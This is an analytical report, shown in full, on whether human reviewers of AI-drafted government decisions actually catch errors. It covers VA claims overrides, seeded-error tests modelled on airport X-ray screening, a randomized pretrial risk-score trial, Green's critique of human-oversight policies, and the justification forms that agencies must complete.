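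Reviewing 300 random drafts as well as the flagged ones barely changes the number of errors, because reviewers catch about three and introduce about three. The extra 150 hours provide an estimate of what the flags miss and a way to find new faults. Full approval finds a new fault quickly only if reviewers record their corrections and someone compares them across reviewers. With 42 reviewers, each would see an affected draft only about once every four days and might correct it without suspecting a pattern.

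The comparison depends most on what share of the errors is in the flagged drafts. If the share is at least a quarter, reviewing flagged drafts plus a random sample does as well as six-minute approval of every draft and takes 350 fewer hours. To match thirty-minute approval, the share would have to be about 63%. An office that has not measured this share cannot know which arrangement is better. The results also assume that reviewers catch 80% of errors in both flagged and unflagged drafts, although people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

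The type of error can also change the choice. Suppose half of the 300 errors are wrongful denials, and every false correction turns a grant into a denial or the reverse. With six-minute approval, officials would miss 75 wrongful denials and create about 79 new ones, leaving about 154, slightly more than the 150 with no review. If they spent the same 1,000 hours on a thirty-minute check of every denial, only 30 wrongful denials would remain. All 150 wrongful grants would also remain, and false corrections would add about 19 more. An office that considers wrongful denials much worse than wrongful grants should prefer the second approach, along with checks on a random sample of grants.

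An agency can also use different arrangements for different stages of one process. The State of Oregon accepts that human review of a sample may be enough for repetitive work such as reading scanned forms, but wants more detailed requirements for higher-risk uses. The benefits office could check a sample of the software's payslip readings, have an official approve each denial and monitor the total number of grants.

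### When there are too few reviewers

In July 2026 a House subcommittee questioned officials about technology for VA disability claims. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said VA had 2,700 fewer claims examiners than in January 2025, making it harder to keep a human in the loop. Robert Orifici, VA's acting deputy chief information officer, said a trained employee decides every disability claim and AI only supports them. His statement did not cover the separate death benefits that software can grant on its own.

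By a rough estimate, the 2,700 lost examiners could have spent nearly 80 minutes on each claim. VA processed more than two million disability claims in the first eight months of the fiscal year, according to Legis1, or about 250,000 a month. If each examiner had 120 hours a month for claims, as reviewers do in the benefits office, together they would supply 324,000 hours a month. Automation may have saved that much time. VA says its average processing time fell from 141.5 days to 80.7 and its accuracy reached 94%, the highest in two years.

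But the accuracy figure counts each medical condition separately, as KSL explains. If errors were independent, a claim with five conditions would have a 27% chance of containing at least one error. AFGE, a union that represents 320,000 VA employees, also disputes that automation always saves time. In its *Statement for the Record* (2026), it says the software misidentifies the conditions veterans are claiming and marks claims as ready when they are not, leaving staff to correct the errors. The union has an interest in protecting jobs, but VA could count these errors.

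VA's assurance also doesn't establish how closely the employee looks. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) describes a Philadelphia official who gave final approval to other employees' decisions, not AI drafts, on about 85,300 claims in three years. The official spent an average of 4.7 minutes on each, compared with about 21 minutes for others in the same role. Investigators found at least one error in 27 of 32 randomly sampled claims, though some errors were procedural and did not affect payments.

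The official still met VA's quality target. Reviewers checked three random cases a month, less than 1% of the official's work, but the small sample can't fully explain the result. If 84% of cases contained an error, three random cases would almost always include one, so the reviewers must have missed errors or defined errors more narrowly. Managers eventually limited the official to eight to ten approvals an hour, but did not check whether the official opened the necessary documents. Unusually fast approval should by itself trigger an extra review.

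People make mistakes even when they work at an ordinary pace. VA OIG's *Review of VBA’s Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimates that staff made at least one error in about 34% of cases involving cuts to veterans' compensation.

Work that passes from software to staff needs checking too. At the hearing, the subcommittee's chair described a veteran who listed 14 conditions on a form that the software could not read properly. The software sent the form to an employee, as intended, but the employee entered only one condition. A VA official could not say where the department would count that error, according to *Barrett, VA Officials Discuss IT Modernization And Claim Processing* (Office of Rep. Tom Barrett, 2026).

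Suppose the benefits office lost three of the nine reviewers who approve every draft. The remaining six would have 720 hours a month, or 4.3 minutes per draft, even less than the Philadelphia official took. They could instead spend 650 hours checking 1,000 flagged drafts and 300 random ones for thirty minutes each, but only if the law allowed the office to issue the other 8,700 decisions without human review. If an agency is required, or has promised, to have an employee decide every case, it can protect the time for each decision only by hiring more people or letting claimants wait longer.

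## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

The benefits office has compared its options by assuming that reviewers catch 50% of wrong drafts in six minutes and 80% in thirty. If the true figures are lower, a different arrangement may be better, so the office has to measure them. The tests range from reading a software log, which takes almost no effort, to running a randomized trial, which can take years.

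### Review times and override rates

The office's software can record how long each draft stays open and whether the reviewer changed it. Review times can show that a check was too short, since nobody can compare a letter with a file of payslips in 20 seconds. A long time proves little, because the reviewer may have left the draft open while doing something else. A log of the documents each reviewer opened is somewhat better. A reviewer who never opened the payslips can't have checked the income, but opening them doesn't prove that the reviewer read them.

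The override rate, the share of drafts that reviewers change, sets an upper limit on the catch rate:

catch rate ≤ override rate / share of drafts that are wrong

If 3% of drafts are wrong and a reviewer changes 0.5% of them, the reviewer catches at most a sixth of the errors, even if every change is a real correction. The office can use this limit to find reviewers who approve nearly everything, as long as it allows for the kind of claims they handle. Only 1.5% of the drafts for simple households are wrong, so a reviewer who handles only those and changes 0.5% of them could catch up to a third of the errors.

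A higher override rate could mean almost anything. Suppose three reviewers each check 1,000 drafts, of which 30 are wrong, and each changes 25.

| Reviewer | Wrong drafts corrected | Right drafts spoiled | Catch rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0 | 83% | 5 |
| B | 15 | 10 | 50% | 25 |
| C | 1 | 24 | 3% | 53 |

All three have an override rate of 2.5%, but C leaves more wrong decisions than the software made alone. A target for overrides would not help, because reviewers could meet it by changing correct drafts.

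### Checking the changes

To tell these reviewers apart, someone has to examine what they changed. In a month of six-minute checks, the office's reviewers make about 247 changes, of which 150 are real corrections and 97 are false. A second official could take 100 changes at random and decide each case from the record, without knowing which version came from the AI. About 61 of the changes would be right, with a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 70%. Because the whole interval is above 50%, review probably removes more errors than it adds. The office can leave accepted drafts out of this comparison because they are the same with or without review.

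VA used to check staff overrides of its disability claims software but stopped. The software warns staff when a decision seems to break a rule, and it calculates disability ratings and payment start dates. Staff can override it when the result does not fit the evidence or current policy. People who review modern AI output face a similar choice, but VA's software applies fixed rules, so this case does not test how people handle modern AI. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) examined a random sample of 244 overrides from an estimated 50,800 between April and September 2024.

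| What staff overrode | Estimated overrides | Sampled | Unwarranted or without a valid justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings against rating the same symptoms twice | 25,900 | 61 | 36% |
| Warnings against re-examining a veteran | 660 | 137 | 75% |
| Three other kinds of warning or calculation | 24,100 | 46 | None |

The first two categories together contain about 26,600 overrides, and 37% of them (90% confidence interval 27% to 47%), or about 9,900, were unwarranted or lacked a valid justification. About 5,200 overrides, or one in five of the 26,600, were wrong, which is roughly what the benefits office would call a false correction. Another 4,700 were right but inadequately explained. In one case, an employee ordered an unnecessary re-examination and continued a temporary 100% disability rating that should have dropped to 10%. VA overpaid the veteran by about $16,000 and spent $490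 on the examination.

The clean result for the other three categories is less certain than it looks. For warnings about a benefit for housebound veterans, the sample included only ten of about 11,400 overrides. Finding no errors in ten cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to 26%. VBA, which runs the system, also reviewed overrides in fiscal year 2025, concentrating on those of the rating calculator. It found only 64% accurate, whereas VA OIG considered all 24 that it sampled warranted. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap, so the two reviews must have used different standards or looked at different cases.

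In January 2018, VBA gave its quality teams the job of reviewing overrides. It withdrew the review procedures in February 2019 and had removed the duty by July 2020. The lists had been slow to work through, partly because they included overrides staff had already reversed, and most overrides were correct. Afterwards, some staff assumed they were overriding correctly because nobody told them otherwise. VBA also had no published guidance on what counts as a valid justification, and a quality consultant pointed out that reviewers could not cite an error until staff had been told the standard. One regional office had more than 15,000 overrides waiting for review.

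VA accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations in April 2026. It planned to publish guidance on justifications by 31 July 2026, restore the quality reviews with individual feedback by 31 December, and have a plan for monitoring those reviews by March 2027. VBA is also replacing the old dashboard, which could report on only 90 days at a time. It released a new one in February 2026 but was still testing it, with a target completion date of 31 December. The inspector general had not tested the new dashboard. The inspector general lists all five recommendations as open, but VA may already have written the guidance, because recommendations stay open until VA supplies enough evidence.

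A review of overrides covers only the cases in which staff disagreed with the software. It can't show how often VA staff followed a warning they should have overridden, or how many wrong drafts reviewers at the benefits office accept.

### Blind second review

To find the errors that reviewers accepted, the office can take a random sample of all reviewed cases and have a second official decide each one from the record. The second official sees neither the AI's draft nor the first reviewer's decision. If the two officials disagree, a third person settles the case. The office then compares the result with the original draft and counts the errors the first reviewer corrected, missed or introduced.

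This test measures both the catch rate and the rate of false corrections, but it needs many cases. A sample of 300 contains about nine wrong drafts. If the first reviewers caught five of them, the 95% interval for the catch rate would be 27% to 81%. The office would need about 1,700 cases to include 50 wrong drafts. At an hour each, those cases would take more time than a six-minute check of all 10,000 drafts.

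Two officials can also make the same mistake, such as the wage averaging in Michigan. Whoever settles the cases should therefore check the office's usual practice against the law, and the office should contact some claimants.

### Planting known errors

To get enough wrong drafts for a test, an office can put drafts with known errors, called seeded errors, into the queue and count how many the reviewers correct. If they catch 30 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. Across that interval, with thirty-minute checks of every draft and a 1% false correction rate, between 181 and 259 wrong decisions would remain each month. Even the bottom of the interval is above the 32% that reviewers need to break even, so 50 seeded errors are enough to show that review helps, but not how much. With 200 seeded errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow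 to between 53% and 67%.

The result depends on which errors the office plants. Suppose 25 of the 50 planted errors are wrong income figures and 25 are missing disability supplements. Reviewers might catch 23 of the wrong figures and seven of the missing supplements. The total is still 30, but the overall rate of 60% doesn't show that reviewers caught 92% of the wrong figures and only 28% of the omissions. The office should draw the planted errors from those it has found in random samples and appeals, and report results for each type separately.

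Reviewers also need to believe that a seeded draft is an ordinary AI draft. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers saw an unfairly harsh grading error. They were significantly less likely to correct it if they believed an AI system rather than a person had made it. In the Dutch experiments on civil servants, by contrast, people followed an algorithm no more than they followed a human expert. The teachers' task was closer to the benefits office's, because they could correct a known error in finished work.

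Airport security has used seeding for years. In threat image projection, software inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the X-ray again without the inserted image. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag itself.

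The best evidence on how well this measures performance comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, who analysed about 1.2 million projected images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the projected threats also did better in these tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected threats had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

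The scores were still higher than the covert test results, in which screeners found 79% of the items on average. A screener who finds 90% of projected threats should therefore not be expected to find 90% of real ones. One reason for the gap may be that some projected images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this could undermine the method. Buser and colleagues cite research in which screeners judged about a third of the images at one airport to be unrealistic.

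It is less clear whether projection makes screeners better at finding real threats. More frequent targets and immediate feedback should help, but the airport had no comparison group working without projected images. Scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images.

Airports also have to decide when a score is reliable enough to judge an individual screener. About 100 projected images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. That is adequate for comparing groups, but for decisions that affect someone's job, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 images. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* also recommends pooling data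 and using a large, representative library of images.

The airport inserted a threat into about 2.9% of bags. At that rate, each of the nine officials who make six-minute checks would see about 32 seeds a month and reach 100 in about three months. An official who makes thirty-minute checks would see seven a month and need more than a year to reach 100. The office should therefore use early results to judge the review process, not individual reviewers. Seeding at this rate would nearly double the share of wrong drafts in the queue. Since people find more errors when errors are common, the catch rate might fall if the office stopped seeding after the test.

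Seeding live casework carries a risk that airports largely avoid, because a planted error could reach a claimant. The office needs several safeguards:

- It should use copies of closed cases, with personal details changed, so that no real claimant waits for a test draft.
- The software should block every letter and payment from a seeded case, whatever the reviewer decides, and staff should confirm each day that they have removed all the seeds.
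- Seeded cases must stay out of official records, error statistics and data used to train the AI.
- Reviewers should know that the office plants errors, but not where, and should learn the right answer soon after each one.
- The office should replace seeds regularly. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year.

Seeded errors also measure only the catch rate. A reviewer who changed every draft would catch every seeded error, so the office still has to check for false corrections.

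### Testing the whole decision

Even good reviewers may not make the combination of person and AI better than either alone. A randomized trial can test whether they do. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) suggests that the ideal design may be to randomize which cases come with the AI's output.

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial of this kind from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. After an arrest, a court official decides whether to release the person on a signed promise or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a simple points formula, uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The officials made the decision themselves in every hearing, but received the assessment in only a randomly chosen half.

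To get around the unknown outcomes for people given cash bail, Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the two halves of the trial. Suppose each half has 1,000 people, with these invented results:

| Outcome | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then arrested again | 150 | 145 |
| Released, not arrested again | 600 | 595 |
| Given cash bail | 250 | 260 |

1. Chance decided who was in each half, so both should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released.
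2. With the score, officials released five fewer of these people, so they must have imposed unnecessary cash bail on five more.
3. They also released five fewer people who were then arrested again.
4. The two changes cancel out, so the score did not change the total number of wrong decisions.

This works only if the score affects people solely through the official's decision. It fails if arrested people behave differently because they know about the score.

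No official let the formula decide alone, but the researchers knew what it would have recommended in every case. They lacked information about people who were given cash bail by the official but would have been released by the formula. They calculated the best and worst possible results for that group, which gives a range for the formula's performance.

In 1,891 first arrests, officials' decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when they didn't see it and 76% when they did. Seeing it didn't make their decisions significantly more accurate or make them noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to reject. The formula alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the officials did. The evidence favoured officials over the formula if one unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new arrest. At lower values the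 result was unclear, and the evidence didn't favour the formula at any value tested.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an older language model, and found that it too would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. They gave it only the information that the formula uses, so we can infer little from the result about what a current model could do with a full case file.

These results come from interim data on around 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method. The same officials handled both halves of the trial, so habits they formed in cases with the score could have carried over to cases without it, making the two halves look more alike. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate how officials' responses and the assignment of cases can bias the measured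 effect.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports similar final results after two years of follow-up. The assessment modestly shifted decisions towards its recommendations. For example, among people with the second-highest score for new crime, officials released 45% on a signed promise when they saw the assessment and 58% when they did not. But 28% of people in the assessment group were accused of new crimes, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

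Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well, and bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If the second explanation is right, even perfect bail decisions could have prevented few crimes. An agency could then spend years training reviewers without improving outcomes.

*End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that, from January 2020, Dane County officials would receive the assessment for all eligible people in custody. This ended the comparison group four years before the final report. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* acknowledges that the tool did not bring the hoped-for improvements and treats the findings as part of a continuing discussion about pretrial practice.

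A later analysis of a trial in Utah shows why an agency can't assume that another's result will hold for it. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied the same assessment in 9,855 cases, with local rules for turning scores into recommendations. The Utah judges were harsher than the formula, whereas the officials in Dane County had been more lenient than it. The Utah judges imposed cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases without the assessment and 46.1% with it. Whether the assessment improved decisions depended on how heavily the researchers weighed the harms of bail against those of new crime. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) concludes from the wider research that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

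The benefits office could similarly compare the AI's original drafts, the decisions after review, and the 125 claims a month that officials decide without AI.

### When reviewers fail

The office should decide what result counts as failure before it runs a test. A catch rate below the 32% break-even point should count as failure. The office should require a much higher catch rate where an error could leave someone without income.

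**More time** helps only if reviewers are missing errors because they are rushed. The office can test this by planting 50 errors in six-minute checks and 50 similar ones in thirty-minute checks. If reviewers catch 25 in the shorter checks and 40 in the longer ones, the difference is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18, so the extra time almost certainly helps. If they catch 25 in each, switching to the longer checks would mean paying for 4,000 more hours a month with little evidence of benefit.

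**Redesign** makes more sense when reviewers keep missing the same type of error. If they miss disability supplements even when given thirty minutes, the office could show them which medical documents the draft does not cite, or have them decide on the supplement before they see the draft. Feedback may also help. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites evidence that people judge AI advice and their own accuracy better if they learn the right answer after each case. Reviewers seldom learn it in ordinary work, but the office can tell them after each seeded error. The office then has to test the new design with different seeded errors, because reviewers may have learned the old ones.

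If the office can't give reviewers enough time for every draft, it may be better to have them check only flagged cases and a random sample, provided the law allows the office to issue the other decisions without approval. But reviewers who miss supplements in ordinary drafts will probably miss them in flagged ones too, so the office needs to fix that weakness first.

**Withdrawal** is the right choice if too many serious errors remain after these changes, or if officials do better without the AI. The office needs its human-only group to judge whether they do. With the AI and six-minute checks, 247 decisions a month are wrong. Without the AI, that number would rise to 500 if officials get 5% of claims wrong, but fall to 200 if they get only 2% wrong. The office could also withdraw the AI only from the claims it handles badly, such as those involving disability. A tool that changes nothing,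 which seems to be true of the assessment in Dane County, is also a candidate for withdrawal because it still takes money and staff time.

While it decides, the office should hold any decision that could cause irreversible harm until someone has checked it properly. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it. Retraining reviewers won't solve that if they have six minutes and no access to the medical records. The office also has to reopen decisions its reviewers have already approved. If a test shows that reviewers overlook most missing supplements, the office should identify people with disabilities in past claims and check whether each received the right amount.

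## Writing and judging the justification

The benefits office can learn how many errors its reviewers catch, but an auditor, a legislator or a claimant's lawyer can't watch those reviewers work and has to rely on what the office writes down. A useful justification includes enough figures for them to check the office's reasoning and to tell later if it was wrong.

### What an agency should justify

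1. **Why it uses AI at all.** The agency should compare the AI with its current process and with simpler remedies, such as a clearer form or more staff.
2. **Which errors matter, and how fast they do harm.** A wrongful denial can leave someone without food money within days, while a small overpayment may do little harm for months.
3. **Why it chose this arrangement.** The answer should cover the type of review, the share of outputs and the cadence.
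4. **Whether reviewers can do the task.** The evidence should include a catch rate and a rate of false corrections, with margins of error.
5. **What reviewers have to work with.** This means minutes per case, training, access to records and authority to act.
6. **Which errors will remain, and who accepts them.** The agency should estimate a number and name a person.
7. **What would make it tighten review or stop the system.** It should choose these results before it sees them.

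The answers also have to fit together. An office might write that wrongful denials matter most and then describe a random check of 3% of all drafts. Each answer sounds reasonable on its own, but the check would miss nearly every wrongful denial.

### Green's argument against human oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that agencies should have to write such justifications because governments rely on human reviewers without evidence that they help. He surveyed 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents on controversial US risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare. He found them by searching, so they are not a random sample.

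Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made solely by a machine, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people.

An agency can escape a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Discretion helps only if officials know when to depart from the algorithm, and most of the research Green cites suggests that they don't. US judges, for example, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Policies on meaningful human involvement don't define it precisely, but they generally expect reviewers to be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. In studies Green cites, explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, and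 automation bias persisted after training. He also sees a mismatch between the reviewers and their task, because agencies usually adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check it.

Green's other main claim is that these policies make faulty systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that cannot change any decision, and that if it can, the court should have examined whether it was good enough to do so.

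Reviewers can also take the blame for choices their superiors made. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers who used the system. Some of his objections would remain even if reviewers made no mistakes, because an accurate tool can still violate rights or expand surveillance.

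He therefore proposes "institutional oversight", in two stages. In the first, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions must justify that use in writing. The agency rules out uses that violate fundamental rights, then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
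|---|---|---|
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if rigorous research shows a benefit |
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

In the benefits office, income and household size settle most claims, so a well-tested system would fall in the top left cell. Green warns that too much human involvement there could make decisions worse, as the office's false corrections do when nearly all the drafts are correct. Claims that depend on how far an illness limits someone's life need more discretion, so people would decide them without AI until the office had evidence that it helped.

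If people and the algorithm will work together, Green wants experiments before deployment, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. The agency must also plan how to monitor its staff's use of the algorithm after deployment.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and waits for approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. For local governments, Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests a version of notice and comment, the US procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains how the final rule responds to them.

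### How well the argument holds up

Green's claim about what people can do is too strong. He acknowledges that call workers in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores, but counters with a study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgments worse. The social workers in the later US county trial and the airport screeners in the covert tests also did fairly well. These people had advantages that many reviewers lack, such as the original records, daily discussion with colleagues or immediate feedback.

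Other evidence is closer to Green's view. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of more than a hundred studies in which combinations of people and AI performed worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Combining them reduced performance on decisions and improved it on creative tasks. The combinations also did worse when the AI was better than the people, so reviewers may add less as systems improve. But matching the better of the two is a demanding standard. An office whose officials used to get 5% of claims wrong would still gain from a combination that gets 2.5% wrong, even if the AI alone would get 2% wrong.

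The evidence is too mixed to show that human review generally works or generally fails. Green's proposal depends only on the weaker premise that an agency can't assume its reviewers are effective, and that premise is sound. Most of his evidence is about people who judge individual outputs as the algorithm produces them, so it gives little reason to doubt randomized review.

A practical objection is that public approval takes time. If the benefits office would make 500 wrong decisions a month without AI instead of 247 with it, a six-month wait for approval would cause about 1,500 more wrong decisions. If it would make only 200 without AI, the wait would prevent about 280. Because the office can't know in advance which case applies, it makes sense to approve a small trial first and decide on the full system later.

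A council also couldn't vote on every monthly software update. It could approve the purpose, the acceptable number of errors and the conditions for stopping, then vote again only after a "significant modification". OMB's M-25-21 defines this as a change that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading.

The second stage may also give the public less power than Green suggests. A city council can refuse permission, but under notice and comment the agency makes the final decision, subject to court review. For high-impact AI, OMB recommends methods such as public hearings and requests for comment, but it doesn't give the public a veto.

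Written justifications can also become a formality. In *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), the European non-profit law centre ECNL warns that organisations will be tempted to reduce the EU's assessment to a checklist. It says the assessment must inform the decision to deploy a system, not merely justify it afterwards. The Spanish consumer organisation CECU, in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), also argues against relying only on closed questionnaires and wants refusal to remain possible throughout.

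Australian agencies' published statements on AI can be bland. ANU Cybernetics, at the Australian National University, marks the wording that these statements share, and labels some sentences in one department's statement "template language". Standard wording is harmless when it describes a standard rule, but it is less useful for a claim that readers can't test, such as "We always use AI with human oversight or intervention", which appears in one of the statements ANU Cybernetics tracks. Demanding evidence, as Green does, offers some protection, because an agency can't copy the rate at which its own reviewers catch errors from a template.

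### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues call this kind of reassurance "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They trace part of the confusion to two meanings of "loop". Someone who keeps a colleague in the loop passes on information and usually expects no action. In an engineer's control loop, a controller receives readings from sensors and sends instructions back to the machine. Because "human in the loop" suggests both meanings, an official who has only received information can sound like someone in control. Most decision systems have no return path. A benefits decision, for example, goes to the claimant and doesn't change the payslips it was based on.

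Green mainly objects to policies that let a nominal reviewer excuse a bad system, while Wilson and colleagues object to language that hides how nominal the reviewer is. They suggest asking whether the human helps train the system or takes part in its decisions. If the human takes part in decisions, they ask what effect the human has and whether any work provides evidence of it. If the human has no evident effect, they consider the claim of human involvement likely to be humanwashing.

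Their paper is an argument and does not measure how common the practice is. An agency that has never tested its reviewers may still have good ones, but it should not present them to the public as a proven safeguard until it tests them.

### What existing forms require

Official forms rarely require the evidence that Green wants.

| Form | Who reviews which outputs | How often | Evidence that reviewers catch errors | Remaining risk |
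|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 impact assessment | No separate item | Schedule for reassessing the system | No separate item | An official signs to accept it |
| 2025 US inventory | No question | No question | No question | No question about who accepts it |
| Oregon's sheet | Required | Left to planned monitoring | Not required | Reviewers take responsibility for outputs |
| Australia's tool | Roles, including who can stop the system | Monitoring intervals | A check on safeguards against over-reliance | An overall rating |
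| EU assessment | Human oversight measures | How often the agency uses the system | No separate item | A plan to reduce risks |

M-25-21 is strongest on who accepts the risk. An independent reviewer, who works in the agency but did not help develop the system, must look for gaps in the impact assessment. The official who signs to accept the risk must receive the reviewer's comments, and so can't easily claim ignorance later. OMB encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the results of the programme, which partly addresses Green's worry about blaming frontline staff. Agencies must also compare the AI's expected benefit with existing processes, and consider the effects of not using it. They could describe human review among their planned mitigation measures, but the assessment doesn't have to state the type, coverage or frequency of that review.

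The inventory gives outsiders less information. For 2025, OMB set nine questions on risk management for fully deployed high-impact uses, seven of them multiple choice. Agencies report whether they have safeguards such as monitoring, trained operators, a fail-safe and an appeal process. An office that examines each draft for 30 minutes and one that approves each in 20 seconds could give identical answers. OMB could easily add a question about the frequency of review. The UK government consulted on a self-assessment tool in which organisations report whether they review their processes for detecting unfairness at least twice a year, once a year or less often.

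Oregon requires agencies to document what people must review, who may review it and who gives final approval. A log of reviews is optional, and an ordinary sign-off is often enough. For low-risk uses, reviewers scan the output and verify facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates and amounts. Where Oregon accepts sampling for batch work, it sets no sample size.

Before releasing an output, Oregon's reviewers should be able to say, "If this is wrong, it's on me." That may encourage care, but it also makes the reviewer the obvious person to blame. Blaming the reviewer is fair only if they had the time and records to find the error, so Oregon's sheet would be better with a line for minutes per case.

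Australia's tool covers more of the practical work. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) tells agencies to outline alternatives that do not use AI, propose monitoring intervals and be ready to disengage the system quickly. It also suggests ways to prevent over-reliance, such as offering users several options instead of a single answer. Agencies should then study users' decisions to see whether these safeguards work. Of all the forms, this comes closest to meeting Green's demand for evidence, though an agency could carry out such a study without learning its catch rate. The Digital Transformation Agency had tested an earlier draft of the tool with 21 volunteer agencies, according to its *About the AI impact assessment tool*.

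The accompanying policy, set out in the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, requires agencies to finish the assessment before deployment and update it after a material change. A board or senior executive must oversee each high-risk use and receive a review of it at least every 12 months. If reviews are 12 months apart, the benefits office's supplement fault could cause 2,400 wrong decisions between them.

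When the EU's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems start in December 2027, public bodies that use such systems, including systems for benefits, will have to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment must include the people affected, the risks to their rights and the human oversight measures, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment guide*. Agencies must also state how often they will use the system, which is different from how often anyone will review it.

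The quality of these assessments may depend on the template that the European Commission planned to develop during 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The model in ECNL's *Fundamental rights impact assessments* has a separate phase for deciding whether to deploy the system and reporting publicly. Including such a phase would bring the EU assessment closer to Green's second stage, although publication alone would not let the public refuse.

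### A sample justification

Suppose half of the benefits office's 300 wrong drafts are wrongful denials, and the law allows the office to issue grants without human approval. The office has also run a trial and tested its reviewers. Its one-page justification could read as follows (the results are invented for this example).

| Question | The office's answer |
|---|---|
| Why use AI? | In a randomized trial, officials without AI got 75 of 1,500 claims wrong (5%). The AI's drafts were wrong in 45 of 1,500 (3%). A clearer form would prevent some wrong income figures but would not help officials read medical letters. |
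| Which errors matter, and how fast? | Wrongful denials matter most, because they can leave people without income within days. The office can usually correct wrongful grants later. |
| Why this arrangement? | Officials check all 2,000 monthly denials before the letters go out. They also check 75 random grants a week, because wrongful grants rarely lead to appeals. An analyst follows the daily denial rate. Checking every draft this thoroughly would take 5,000 hours a month, and the office has 1,200. |
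| Can reviewers do the task? | Before launch, they corrected 160 of 200 planted errors (80%, with a 95% interval of 74% to 85%). They caught 92 of 100 wrong income figures but only 68 of 100 missing facts, so the software now lists every document a draft does not cite. They wrongly changed 3 of 300 correct drafts (1%, with an interval of 0.2% to 2.9%). |
| What time, training and authority do they have? | Ten reviewers spend thirty minutes on each draft and check at most 12 a day. All have decided claims without AI. They can open the full record, call the claimant and change any draft. The analyst can hold letters without a manager's approval. |
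| Which errors will remain, and who accepts them? | The office expects about 33 wrongful denials and 164 wrongful grants a month. The director of benefits accepts this risk by signing. An independent reviewer from another division considers the number of wrongful grants too high, and the office has attached her comments. |
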